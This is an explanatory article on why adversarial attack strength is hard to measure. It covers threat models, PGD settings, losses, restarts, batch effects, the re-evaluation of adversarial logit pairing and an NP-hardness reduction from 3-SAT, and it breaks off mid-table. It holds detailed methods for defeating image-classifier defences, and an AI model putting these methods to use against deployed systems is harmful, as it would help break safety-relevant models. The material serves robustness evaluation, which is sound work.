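# Why it is hard to measure the strength of an adversarial attack

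## What an adversarial attack is and what its strength could mean

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks, which compute a score for every class and return the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. In an image, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples.

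Research on adversarial attacks is older than deep learning. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against linear spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently worked out how to find them by following gradients. Researchers then proposed defences, but they tested many of them against fairly weak attacks, and stronger attacks later broke those defences.

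Attacks are also used to measure robustness. To support a claim that a model is robust, a developer usually runs attacks on it and counts the inputs on which they fail, but this count depends on the attack as well as on the model. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high robustness score may come from a strong defence or from a weak attack, and that the most widely used benchmark procedure cannot distinguish between the two.

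### Threat models, norms and budgets

No defence works against an attacker who is allowed to do anything, such as rewrite the model's parameters. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one it is often unclear what result would disprove the claim.

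An attacker may want the model to give any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless.

In most work on images, the attacker may make only small changes. The original input x is a list of d numbers (for an image, pixel values scaled between 0 and 1), and δ is the change to it. A norm, written ‖δ‖ₚ, measures the size of δ, and the perturbation budget ε caps that size. Four norms are common. The ℓ0 norm counts how many numbers changed, ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes, ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single number. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a typical setting, lets the attacker shift every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

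Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits give a narrow picture of real attackers. Someone who disguises malware does not care how many bytes change so long as the program still works. They defend norm limits on the grounds that they make robustness a precise quantity, and that a model which fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. However, resisting small changes does not guarantee that a model will resist realistic ones.

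The remaining part is what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, which show how each input number affects the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the replies. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, where the reply includes the model's confidence, from decision-based attacks, where the reply is only a label. It uses "gray-box" for the cases between full knowledge and none. Evaluators of defences generally assume white-box access, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues ask for adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

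### Two forms of the search problem

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, sort gradient-based attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack looks for the worst error within a given ε:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

Here f is the model, y is the correct class, and L is a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The attacker wants the model to choose a wrong class, but the model either does or doesn't. The attack uses the loss instead because it varies smoothly and so has a useful gradient.

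A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to argmax_c f_c(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The expression argmax_c f_c is the class c with the highest score. The minimum-norm problem is harder to handle because the yes-or-no condition is now one of the constraints, and gradient descent cannot work on it directly. A fixed-budget attack tends to return an input that the model misclassifies with confidence and that uses much of the budget, while a minimum-norm attack returns one that has only just crossed into another class.

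Both forms still concern the same quantity, d*(x), which is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify x. An adversarial example exists within budget ε exactly when d*(x) ≤ ε. An evaluator can therefore turn a fixed-budget attack into a rough minimum-norm one by running it at different budgets. Cinà and colleagues double ε after a failure and halve it after a success until they have one budget at which the attack fails and another at which it succeeds, then run a binary search between the two.

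### Projected gradient descent by hand

The standard fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. In its ℓ∞ form it starts from some permitted change, often zero or a random one, and repeats one update:

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + δₜ), y)) )

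The gradient ∇ₓ L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every input number moves by the same amount, the step size α. The projection Π then moves the result to the nearest permitted point, which for ℓ∞ means reducing any change larger than ε to ε. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes only one such step, of size ε.

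A classifier with two inputs is small enough to work through on paper. Let its score be

g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.2

and let it return class A when g is positive and class B otherwise. The input x = (0.6, 0.5) belongs to class A, and the model gets it right, since g = 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.5. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.2 and chooses α = 0.08. To raise the loss the attacker must lower g, which means decreasing x₁ and increasing x₂. Because the classifier is linear, that direction is the same everywhere.

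| Step | Change δ after projection | Altered input | Score g | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0.60, 0.50) | 0.50 | A |
| 1 | (−0.08, +0.08) | (0.52, 0.58) | 0.26 | A |
| 2 | (−0.16, +0.16) | (0.44, 0.66) | 0.02 | A |
| 3 | (−0.20, +0.20) | (0.40, 0.70) | −0.10 | B |

At the third step, the raw update reaches (−0.24, +0.24), which exceeds the budget, so the projection trims it to (−0.20, +0.20). The attack has now succeeded, but it would have failed if the attacker had stopped after two steps, even though the input has an adversarial example.

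### Exact and heuristic attacks

An attack on this classifier needs no search. In ℓ2, the nearest point of the other class lies straight across the boundary line, and the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the change needed to reach it as −g(x)w/‖w‖², where w holds the weights, here (2, −1). This equals (−0.2, +0.1), which has a length of about 0.224. In ℓ∞, the smallest successful change moves both inputs by 0.5/3, or about 0.167, so no attack can succeed at a budget of 0.15.

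In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) call an attack exact if it always finds the smallest change, or if it succeeds whenever an adversarial example exists, and heuristic otherwise. The same attack can be exact on one model and heuristic on another. *DeepFool* (2015) introduced an attack that replaces the model with a linear approximation around the current point, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the class changes. On a linear classifier with two classes, the first step is already optimal. On a neural network, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes, the attack works very well in practice but is not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

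PGD is heuristic on networks for a similar reason. The gradient changes from point to point and the loss has many local peaks, so a run may end at a peak that doesn't cause a misclassification even though a higher one exists within the budget. Exact attacks on networks exist, but the problem they solve is NP-hard in general, so evaluators use heuristic attacks on all but small models.

### Why a measured score is only an upper bound

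Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs a model classifies correctly when nobody attacks it. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a given attack at a given ε. True robust accuracy is the share it would classify correctly under every permitted change, which is the figure a user of the model would want.

The same results can be reported as an attack success rate, which authors calculate in more than one way. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 450 of them. Robust accuracy is 45%. The success rate is 50% if the evaluator counts only the 900 images, and 55% if the 100 that the model already got wrong count as successes. *RobustBlack* (2024) gives the relation success rate = 1 − robust accuracy for a model with 100% clean accuracy. AttackBench counts an input that the model already misclassifies as a success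 at zero distance, so there the relation holds for every model.

The gap between measured and true robust accuracy has a direction. Let V be the set of test inputs that the model misclassifies under some permitted change (including no change), and let Vₐ be the set on which attack a produces an error. Each success comes with an actual altered input, and anyone can check it by measuring the change and running the model once. Every member of Vₐ is therefore a member of V, and for N test inputs

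robust accuracy under a = 1 − |Vₐ|/N ≥ 1 − |V|/N = true robust accuracy.

The two sides are equal only if the attack misses nothing. Running several attacks and pooling their successes enlarges Vₐ and tightens the bound. It is still only a bound because, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes, a more powerful attack may still be discovered. More random testing does little to help. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

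A successful attack produces an altered input that anyone can check, but a failed attack produces no similar proof that an adversarial example doesn't exist. In the worked example, PGD fails at ε = 0.2 if it stops after two steps, and fails at ε = 0.15 however long it runs. The evaluator records the same result both times, even though an adversarial example exists at 0.2 but not at 0.15.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) shows how far the bound can be from the truth by re-testing several published defences, unchanged, against different attacks. One of the main attacks needs no gradients from the model. It nudges the input in random directions and estimates the slope from the changes in output. A defence called PixelDefend had scored 75% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, and fell below 10% in the re-test.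 A denoising defence on the larger ImageNet collection fell from 75% to 0%.

Still, a failed search can be evidence of robustness, and how much depends on the search. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but admitted that isolated higher peaks might exist. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that PGD with a fixed step and no randomness often returns to a point it has already visited. It then repeats the same loop, so the evaluator can stop the run without missing a success that run would have found, though an adversarial example may still lie off its path. For attacks on text, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry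 of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recommends reporting a failed attack together with its search procedure, and not as evidence of robustness against every possible change.

### Three things "strong" can mean

A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is, so evaluators should use a strong one. But authors do not all mean the same thing by "strong".

An attack can be called strong if it succeeds often at a fixed perturbation budget ε. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) states that, at a given ε, lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. This fits the upper-bound argument, because the attack that breaks the most inputs gives the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy at that ε.

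Strength can also mean that the attack needs only small changes. Scionis and colleagues use the word this way, for attacks that succeed with smaller budgets. Papers on minimum-norm attacks usually report the mean or median size of the changes found. The median is the budget at which half the attacks succeed.

Strength can also mean succeeding with little computation. Researchers often measure this in queries, counting each forward pass, which computes the model's output, and each backward pass, which computes a gradient. The count matters most to a black-box attacker, who may have a limited number of queries, but it also matters to evaluators. Doldo and colleagues calculate that one evaluation of the ImageNet test set with 1,000 PGD iterations takes as many passes as 100 rounds of training on the full dataset. Yet against an undefended ImageNet network they needed a median of only three iterations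 per image. Efficiency and thoroughness do not always go together. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues report that an attack called APGD comes close to the smallest known changes but needs more computation than a rival, PDPGD, while the very fast VFGA loses much of its success rate on more complex models.

Some invented figures show how the three meanings can disagree. Suppose three attacks run on the same four inputs, all of which the model classifies correctly at the start:

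| Attack | Sizes of the changes found | Success rate at ε = 0.3 | Mean size | Queries per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | 50% | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0% | 0.4 | 1,000 |
| C | 0.2, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 25% | 0.6 | 10 |

Attack A breaks the most inputs at ε = 0.3, B finds the smallest changes on average, and C uses a hundredth of the resources that either of the others does. At ε = 0.5, B would break all four inputs and go from last place to first on success rate. The ranking also depends on the model. Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest on every model, because each one relies on assumptions about the model, and the best attack on one model may do much worse on another.

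## How step size, iterations, batch size and norm change the result

To run PGD, an evaluator must choose a norm, a budget ε, a step size, a number of iterations, a number of restarts and a loss. Carlini and colleagues warn that different settings can change an attack's success rate by an order of magnitude. The norm and ε define what the attacker may do, while the other settings only affect how well the attack searches for an adversarial example within those limits.

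### Norm and budget belong to the threat model

A developer's claim about a defence includes the norm and ε, so an evaluator who changes either is testing a different claim. If a developer claims that a model resists input changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5, an attack paper must find errors within that limit, according to Carlini and colleagues. Errors under an ℓ∞ limit may be worth publishing, but they do not break the defence.

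No formula converts a budget in one norm into an equivalent budget in another. Shifting each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but the change has an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times a typical ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Shifting a single number by 0.5 stays within that ℓ2 budget but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, so robust accuracy in one norm does not bound robust accuracy in the other.

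A real attacker would use whatever step size, number of iterations, number of restarts and loss worked best. An evaluator can pool the errors found with different settings, just as with different attacks, and each extra setting can lower the upper bound on true robust accuracy but never raise it. The number of iterations is part of the threat model only when the attacker has a limited number of queries. Carlini and colleagues say that few reasonable threat models would allow an attacker who can compute gradients to run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

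### Step size and iterations

In the ℓ∞ form of PGD, each step moves each input number by at most α, so n steps move it by at most nα. If the permitted change is ε = 8/255 and α = 1/255, five steps from the original image can change a pixel value by at most 5/255, so an evaluator who reports the result as robustness at 8/255 has tested nothing beyond 5/255. Reaching the edge of the permitted region takes at least eight steps. If the attack starts at a random point, a pixel value may begin 8/255 below its original value when the most damaging value is 8/255 above it, and covering that distance takes at least sixteen steps. An attack from the original image therefore needs nα ≥ ε to reach the edge, and an attack from a random point needs nα ≥ 2ε to guarantee that every permitted value is within reach. Both are minimums, because the gradient can change sign along the way.

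Some published evaluations used enough steps to reach the edge of the allowed range from the original image, but not to cross the whole range. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) tested a defence on ImageNet at ε = 16/255 with at most 10 steps of at most 2/255. Those steps can cover 20/255 of a range that is 32/255 wide. A pixel value that starts at a uniformly random point in the range has a 3 in 8 chance of being too far from a given end to reach it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the paper used the settings of Mądry and colleagues, 40 steps of 2.55/255 at ε = 76.5/255, which cover 102/255 of a possible 153/255.

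Steps can also be too large. Suppose an attacker may change one pixel value by up to 8 units in either direction, and the model makes an error only when the change lies between 2.5 and 3.5. The loss rises until the change reaches 3 and falls after that.

| Step size | Successive changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 4, 0, 4, … | never succeeds |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 2, 4, … | never succeeds |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | succeeds at the third step |

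With a step of 4 or 2, the attack jumps over the narrow region. The gradient then points backwards, so the attack jumps over the region again, and more iterations do not help. Doldo and colleagues found this kind of loop in PGD with a fixed step.

The effect is less regular on real networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 iterations at seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on robust models for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next one. The loss stopped rising after a few iterations except at extremely small step sizes, which did not give better final results. An attack that shrinks its steps when progress stalls reached a higher loss in every case. Croce and Hein conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading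 measure of an attack's strength.

Croce and Hein also compared step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models. PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4 gave the lowest robust accuracy most often. But 2ε worked best on some models, which they attribute to gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attack without removing the adversarial examples. A step of 2ε moves a pixel value to one end of its allowed range, wherever it started. This is a crude way to search, but it may carry the attack over small bumps in the loss that would trap it at a smaller step size.

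### The choice of loss

The usual loss for PGD is cross-entropy, which is also the usual loss for training classifiers. A network first computes a score zᵢ for each class, known as a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Cross-entropy is −log p_y, where y is the correct class, and its gradient is

∇ₓCE = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ.

The weights pᵢ of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y. When the model is almost certain of the right answer, every weight in the formula is close to zero, and so is the gradient. A computer may round the gradient to exactly zero, and then the attack does not move.

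A developer can cause this without making the model any more robust. Multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1 leaves every decision unchanged but pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. The table below shows this for a model with three classes, the first of which is correct, and includes two other losses. The margin loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, so it is positive exactly when the model makes an error. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits.

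| Logits | 1 − p_y | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 0 | 0.12 | −2 | −0.4 |
| 50, 30, 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −20 | −0.4 |
| 500, 300, 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200 | −0.4 |

Most attacks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which cannot represent 10⁻⁸⁷, so the cross-entropy gradient in the last row is zero. The margin loss still has a useful gradient, though its size depends on the scale of the logits. DLR is the same in every row.

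Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence for which almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and 100 iterations of PGD achieved little. When they divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000, the model's decisions stayed the same, but PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

Across the 43 models, PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4 left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. Using cross-entropy alone would have overestimated robustness by more than four percentage points on average. The margin loss and DLR have nearly the same average, but on individual models the margin loss did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. For models trained to resist ℓ2 changes, the choice of loss made little difference.

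The attacker can also target a particular wrong class even when any error would count as success. Most untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in a chosen one. Carlini and colleagues note that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted attack, although the untargeted problem is easier in theory.

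### Random restarts

A restart runs the whole attack again from a new random point within the budget, and the input counts as broken if any run succeeds. If a single run succeeds with probability p, r independent runs succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʳ. For an input with p = 0.001, ten restarts find an adversarial example about 1% of the time, 1,000 about 63%, and 10,000 almost always.

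In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) ran PGD from 10,000 random points around individual MNIST images and recorded the final losses. For some images, only a few starting points led to a loss above −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Any loss above that value guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the other nine classes must have a higher one.

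The model in that experiment used clean logit pairing, a defence that trains a network to give similar logits to random pairs of images. Plots of its loss around the test images show many local peaks where a run can get stuck. Mądry and colleagues had found the opposite in their own models, where the final losses clustered tightly. A number of restarts that was enough for one defence may therefore be far too low for another. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts have been effective in earlier work, but ten would usually miss the adversarial example in the calculation above.

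### Checking that an attack has converged

An attack has converged when further iterations no longer improve its result. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of iterations for at least a few inputs. If the curve is still rising at the end, the attack needs more iterations. As a simpler test, they suggest doubling the number of iterations and checking whether the attack finds better adversarial examples.

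The number of iterations an attack needs generally grows with ε, the largest change allowed, and shrinks as the step size grows. For ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues expect gradient attacks with a step size of 1 (on the scale from 0 to 255) to converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, though they also cite one case in which gradient descent needed a million. Attacks without gradients may need more than 100,000 queries.

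Plotting the loss for a single input can help show why an attack failed. The loss should move in the attacker's favour at most steps. If it jumps back and forth, Carlini and colleagues suggest a smaller step size.

An attack can pass the doubling test and still be weak. In the example with one pixel value, a step of 4 gives the same result after 100 iterations as after 200, because the attack keeps cycling through the same values. A run that has settled on a low peak also passes. The test shows only that more iterations would not help at the current step size, loss and starting point. Carlini and colleagues therefore also ask evaluators to try other step sizes, to start from random points at least once, and to report every setting and how they chose it.

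### Three meanings of batch size

"Batch size" can mean the number of inputs that an evaluator attacks together, the number of random samples used to estimate one gradient, or, in attacks on language models, the number of prompt changes that the attack tries at each step.

Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, found that attacking images in batches can change the result, although batching should only save time on a graphics processor. They attacked four undefended ImageNet networks on 10,000 images, with batch sizes doubling from 1 to 128. They used a one-step attack and a 32-step PGD, each in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and averaged five runs. Each PGD step had size 2ε/32, so the 32 steps together were just enough to cross the permitted region.

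Larger batches weakened every attack on every model. The success rate of ℓ2 PGD on the InceptionV3 network fell the most, from 94.54% with single images to 85.47% with batches of 128. The effect was smaller for ℓ∞ attacks and on two of the other networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet121.

Redgrave and Crum trace the problem to the standard loss functions in the TensorFlow and PyTorch libraries, which average the loss over the batch. In a batch of 128, averaging divides each image's gradient by 128. In exact arithmetic this would not matter, because the ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient and the ℓ2 attack rescales it to a fixed length. But computers can lose very small numbers through rounding. When Redgrave and Crum summed the losses instead, batch size no longer weakened the attacks. Using less precise 16-bit numbers weakened the attacks at every batch size, but with large batches the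 16-bit attacks that summed the loss often beat the 32-bit attacks that averaged it.

These experiments concern the strength of attacks, despite the paper's title. Redgrave and Crum discuss adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on adversarial examples, but they trained no models to test their claims about it. They argue that weak examples could leave the trained model less robust, and that summing the loss during training would force developers to readjust other settings. They also didn't attack any defended models, so the size of the effect on those models is unknown.

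Batch size has a different meaning in SPSA, the attack without gradients that Uesato and colleagues used to re-test published defences. SPSA picks a random direction v whose entries are all +1 or −1, takes a small step h both ways, and computes

ĝ = v · [L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)]/(2h).

The worked example from the previous section shows why one sample is not enough. The score was g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.2, whose true gradient is (2, −1). With v = (1, 1), the formula gives an estimate of (1, 1), which has the wrong sign for the second input. With v = (1, −1), it gives (3, −3). The average of the two estimates is (2, −1), the true gradient. Each estimate mixes the slope for one input number with random contributions from all the others. An ImageNet picture has more than 100,000 numbers, so a single sample is very noisy. Averaging n samples reduces the noise by a factor of √n.

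Uesato and colleagues measured the effect on an undefended ImageNet network with a clean accuracy of 75%, using 100 images, ε = 2/255 and up to 300 iterations. They ran two other gradient-free attacks, NES and ZOO, in the same way. The table gives the network's accuracy under attack.

| Samples per estimate | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
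| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

An evaluator who ran only ZOO with 256 samples might conclude that this network was fairly robust, although it has no defence. Uesato and colleagues chose 8,192 samples for their main experiments because they cared more about making the attack reliable than about saving computation. Each sample takes two evaluations of the model, so the attack can use about 1.6 million evaluations on one image at their limit of 100 iterations, though many runs finished in fewer than ten.

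### Adversarial logit pairing

The best-known case of poor attack settings is the evaluation of adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which Kannan and colleagues proposed in March 2018. ALP trains a network to give similar logits to an image and to an adversarial version of it. They reported 27.9% robust accuracy on ImageNet against white-box attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Their own version of adversarial training reached 3.9%, and the best earlier defence 1.5%. They took the lowest accuracy across eight kinds of attack, but none ran for more than 10 steps.

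In July 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested a model that Kannan and colleagues had released (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*). Using the model's own evaluation code, they raised the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100, and accuracy dropped significantly. They then ran a standard PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps with the same perturbation budget. The model classified only 0.6% of images correctly, and the attack produced its chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. When the attack could produce any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%.

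Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images and found that ALP sometimes lowered the loss near the original image and made its surface bumpier. The attack needed more steps than on an undefended network, but it still succeeded. Doubling the iterations would probably have exposed the problem. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that different, unreleased models had produced their published figures. The 0.6% therefore shows that the released model was not robust, but nobody outside the original team could check the model that produced the 27.9%.

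In October, Mosbach and colleagues extended the test to smaller datasets and to clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two defences from the ALP paper that need less compute. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. They trained these models themselves because no official versions existed. They searched over step sizes and iteration counts, then added restarts. The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 76.5/255, with step sizes on the scale from 0 to 255.

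| Model | Step 2.55, 40 iterations, 1 run | Step 50, 200 iterations, 1 run | Step 50, 200 iterations, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with ALP | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The first column uses the default settings. For logit squeezing, a larger step and more iterations removed about half of the apparent robustness, and restarts removed most of the rest. SPSA with 8,192 samples, 200 iterations and a single run still left 54.1%, so using many samples did not make up for having no restarts.

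The settings also changed which defence looked better. Adding ALP appears to improve adversarial training by 1.4 points under the default attack, but makes it 2.3 points worse under the strongest attack. The same thing happened on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A released ALP model had the highest robust accuracy under a 10-step attack, at 31.8%, but fell to 10.0% with 400 larger steps and to 3.6% with 100 restarts. A model that used only adversarial training fell from 25.5% to 16.3% under the same attacks.

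ALP seemed to help in some tests. On MNIST, a model trained with ALP but without adversarial training kept 88.9% accuracy against the strongest attack, slightly more than a model trained with adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-10, at ε = 16/255, the ALP model kept 10.7%, compared with at most 7.3% for adversarial training alone. Mosbach and colleagues could not say whether these small gains were real or whether ALP had only made adversarial examples harder to find.

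### The cost of trying every setting

Mosbach and colleagues recommend an exhaustive search over PGD's settings, with many restarts. Even a modest search takes a lot of compute. Five step sizes, four iteration counts, three restart counts and four losses make 240 configurations for a single norm. At 100 gradient steps per image, running all of them on 10,000 images takes 240 million gradient steps.

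That figure counts each configuration as a single run. If the restart counts are 1, 10 and 100, the average configuration needs 37 runs and the total rises to about 8.9 billion steps. The evaluator can avoid some repetition, because a run of 200 iterations at a fixed step size also gives the result at 100, and a set of 100 restarts includes the first ten. Only the 20 combinations of step size and loss then need separate runs. But each combination needs the most iterations and restarts, so if the iteration counts are 40, 60, 100 and 200, the total is still 4 billion steps. The strongest MNIST attack in the table above takes up to 2 million steps per image, 50,000 times as many as the default.

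Evaluators reduce computation most by testing fewer images and by stopping work on an image once any run has successfully attacked it. Mosbach and colleagues used 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points when robust accuracy is near 50%. Stopping early helps least on robust models, because every run fails on most images.

An evaluator cannot find good settings once and reuse them for every defense. On MNIST, switching from the default settings to larger steps and more iterations lowered measured accuracy by 31.6 points for logit squeezing but only 2.5 points for adversarial training. An evaluator who had checked the default settings on adversarial training would have had little reason to distrust them on logit squeezing.

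The best values also differ between inputs to the same model. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) first compared attacks using a single configuration for the whole dataset. They also ran each attack 10 to 16 times on every input, with different settings or starting points, and kept the best result for that input. They consider tuning for each input fairer, but it takes more computation and is less practical. In principle, the two methods can give very different results. If one step size succeeds only on the first 500 of 1,000 images and another succeeds only on the last 500, either one alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, while choosing the better step size for each image gives 0%.

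## Why finding the strongest attack is NP-hard

An evaluator could avoid choosing attack settings by testing every permitted input. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which makes about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. Other exact attacks skip most of these images, but in the worst case, the running time of every known one grows exponentially with the size of the network. Results from complexity theory make it unlikely that anyone will find an exact attack that is fast on every network.

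### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those where every "no" answer has such a proof.

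A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP, and coNP-completeness is defined the same way, with coNP in place of NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (P ≠ NP), though nobody has proved it.

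The proofs about attacks concern ReLU networks. Each hidden unit (or neuron) in such a network takes a weighted sum z of its inputs, plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The decision problem is:

given a ReLU network f, an input x and a budget ε, is there an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)?

If an input has an adversarial example within a given distance, that example is a short proof that one exists. An exact attack, whether fixed-budget or minimum-norm, would determine whether such an example exists, so exact attacks are at least as hard as this decision problem.

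### From a formula to a network

To prove that a problem is NP-hard, it is enough to show that an algorithm for it would also solve some NP-complete problem. For attacks, the usual choice is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. A small example is

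(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c).

The first clause fails only when all three variables are false, and the second only when a and b are true and c is false. The other six of the eight possible assignments make the formula true. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments, and every known algorithm takes exponential time on some formulas.

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU units can compute the logic:

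NOT a = 1 − a

OR(a, b, c) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

AND(u, v) = ReLU(u + v − 1)

The ReLU inside the OR gate outputs 1 when all three inputs are 0, and otherwise outputs 0. The gate therefore outputs 1 whether one, two or three of its inputs are 1. The network AND(OR(a, b, c), OR(1 − a, 1 − b, c)) outputs 1 for exactly the six assignments that make the formula true.

This is not yet enough, because an attacker can also choose fractions. At a = b = c = ½, the inputs to each OR gate add up to 1.5, so both gates return 1 and so does the network. The same would happen with any 3-SAT formula, even one that no assignment makes true. The network needs a device that rewards only the values 0 and 1:

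D(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½).

D(x) is the distance between x and ½. For x between 0 and 1, it reaches its maximum of ½ only at the two ends.

The complete network computes the score

S = D(a) + D(b) + D(c) − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + b − c − 1).

The last two terms are the ReLUs from the two OR gates, and each is a penalty of 1 when its clause is false. Summing the penalties implements the AND gate, since the total is zero only if both clauses hold. The classifier returns class B if S is at least 1.5 and class A otherwise. The attack starts at the centre of the unit cube, (½, ½, ½), with an ℓ∞ budget of ½, so it can reach any point in the cube.

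| Input (a, b, c) | D(a) + D(b) + D(c) | Penalty, first clause | Penalty, second clause | S | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| (1, 0, ½) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A |
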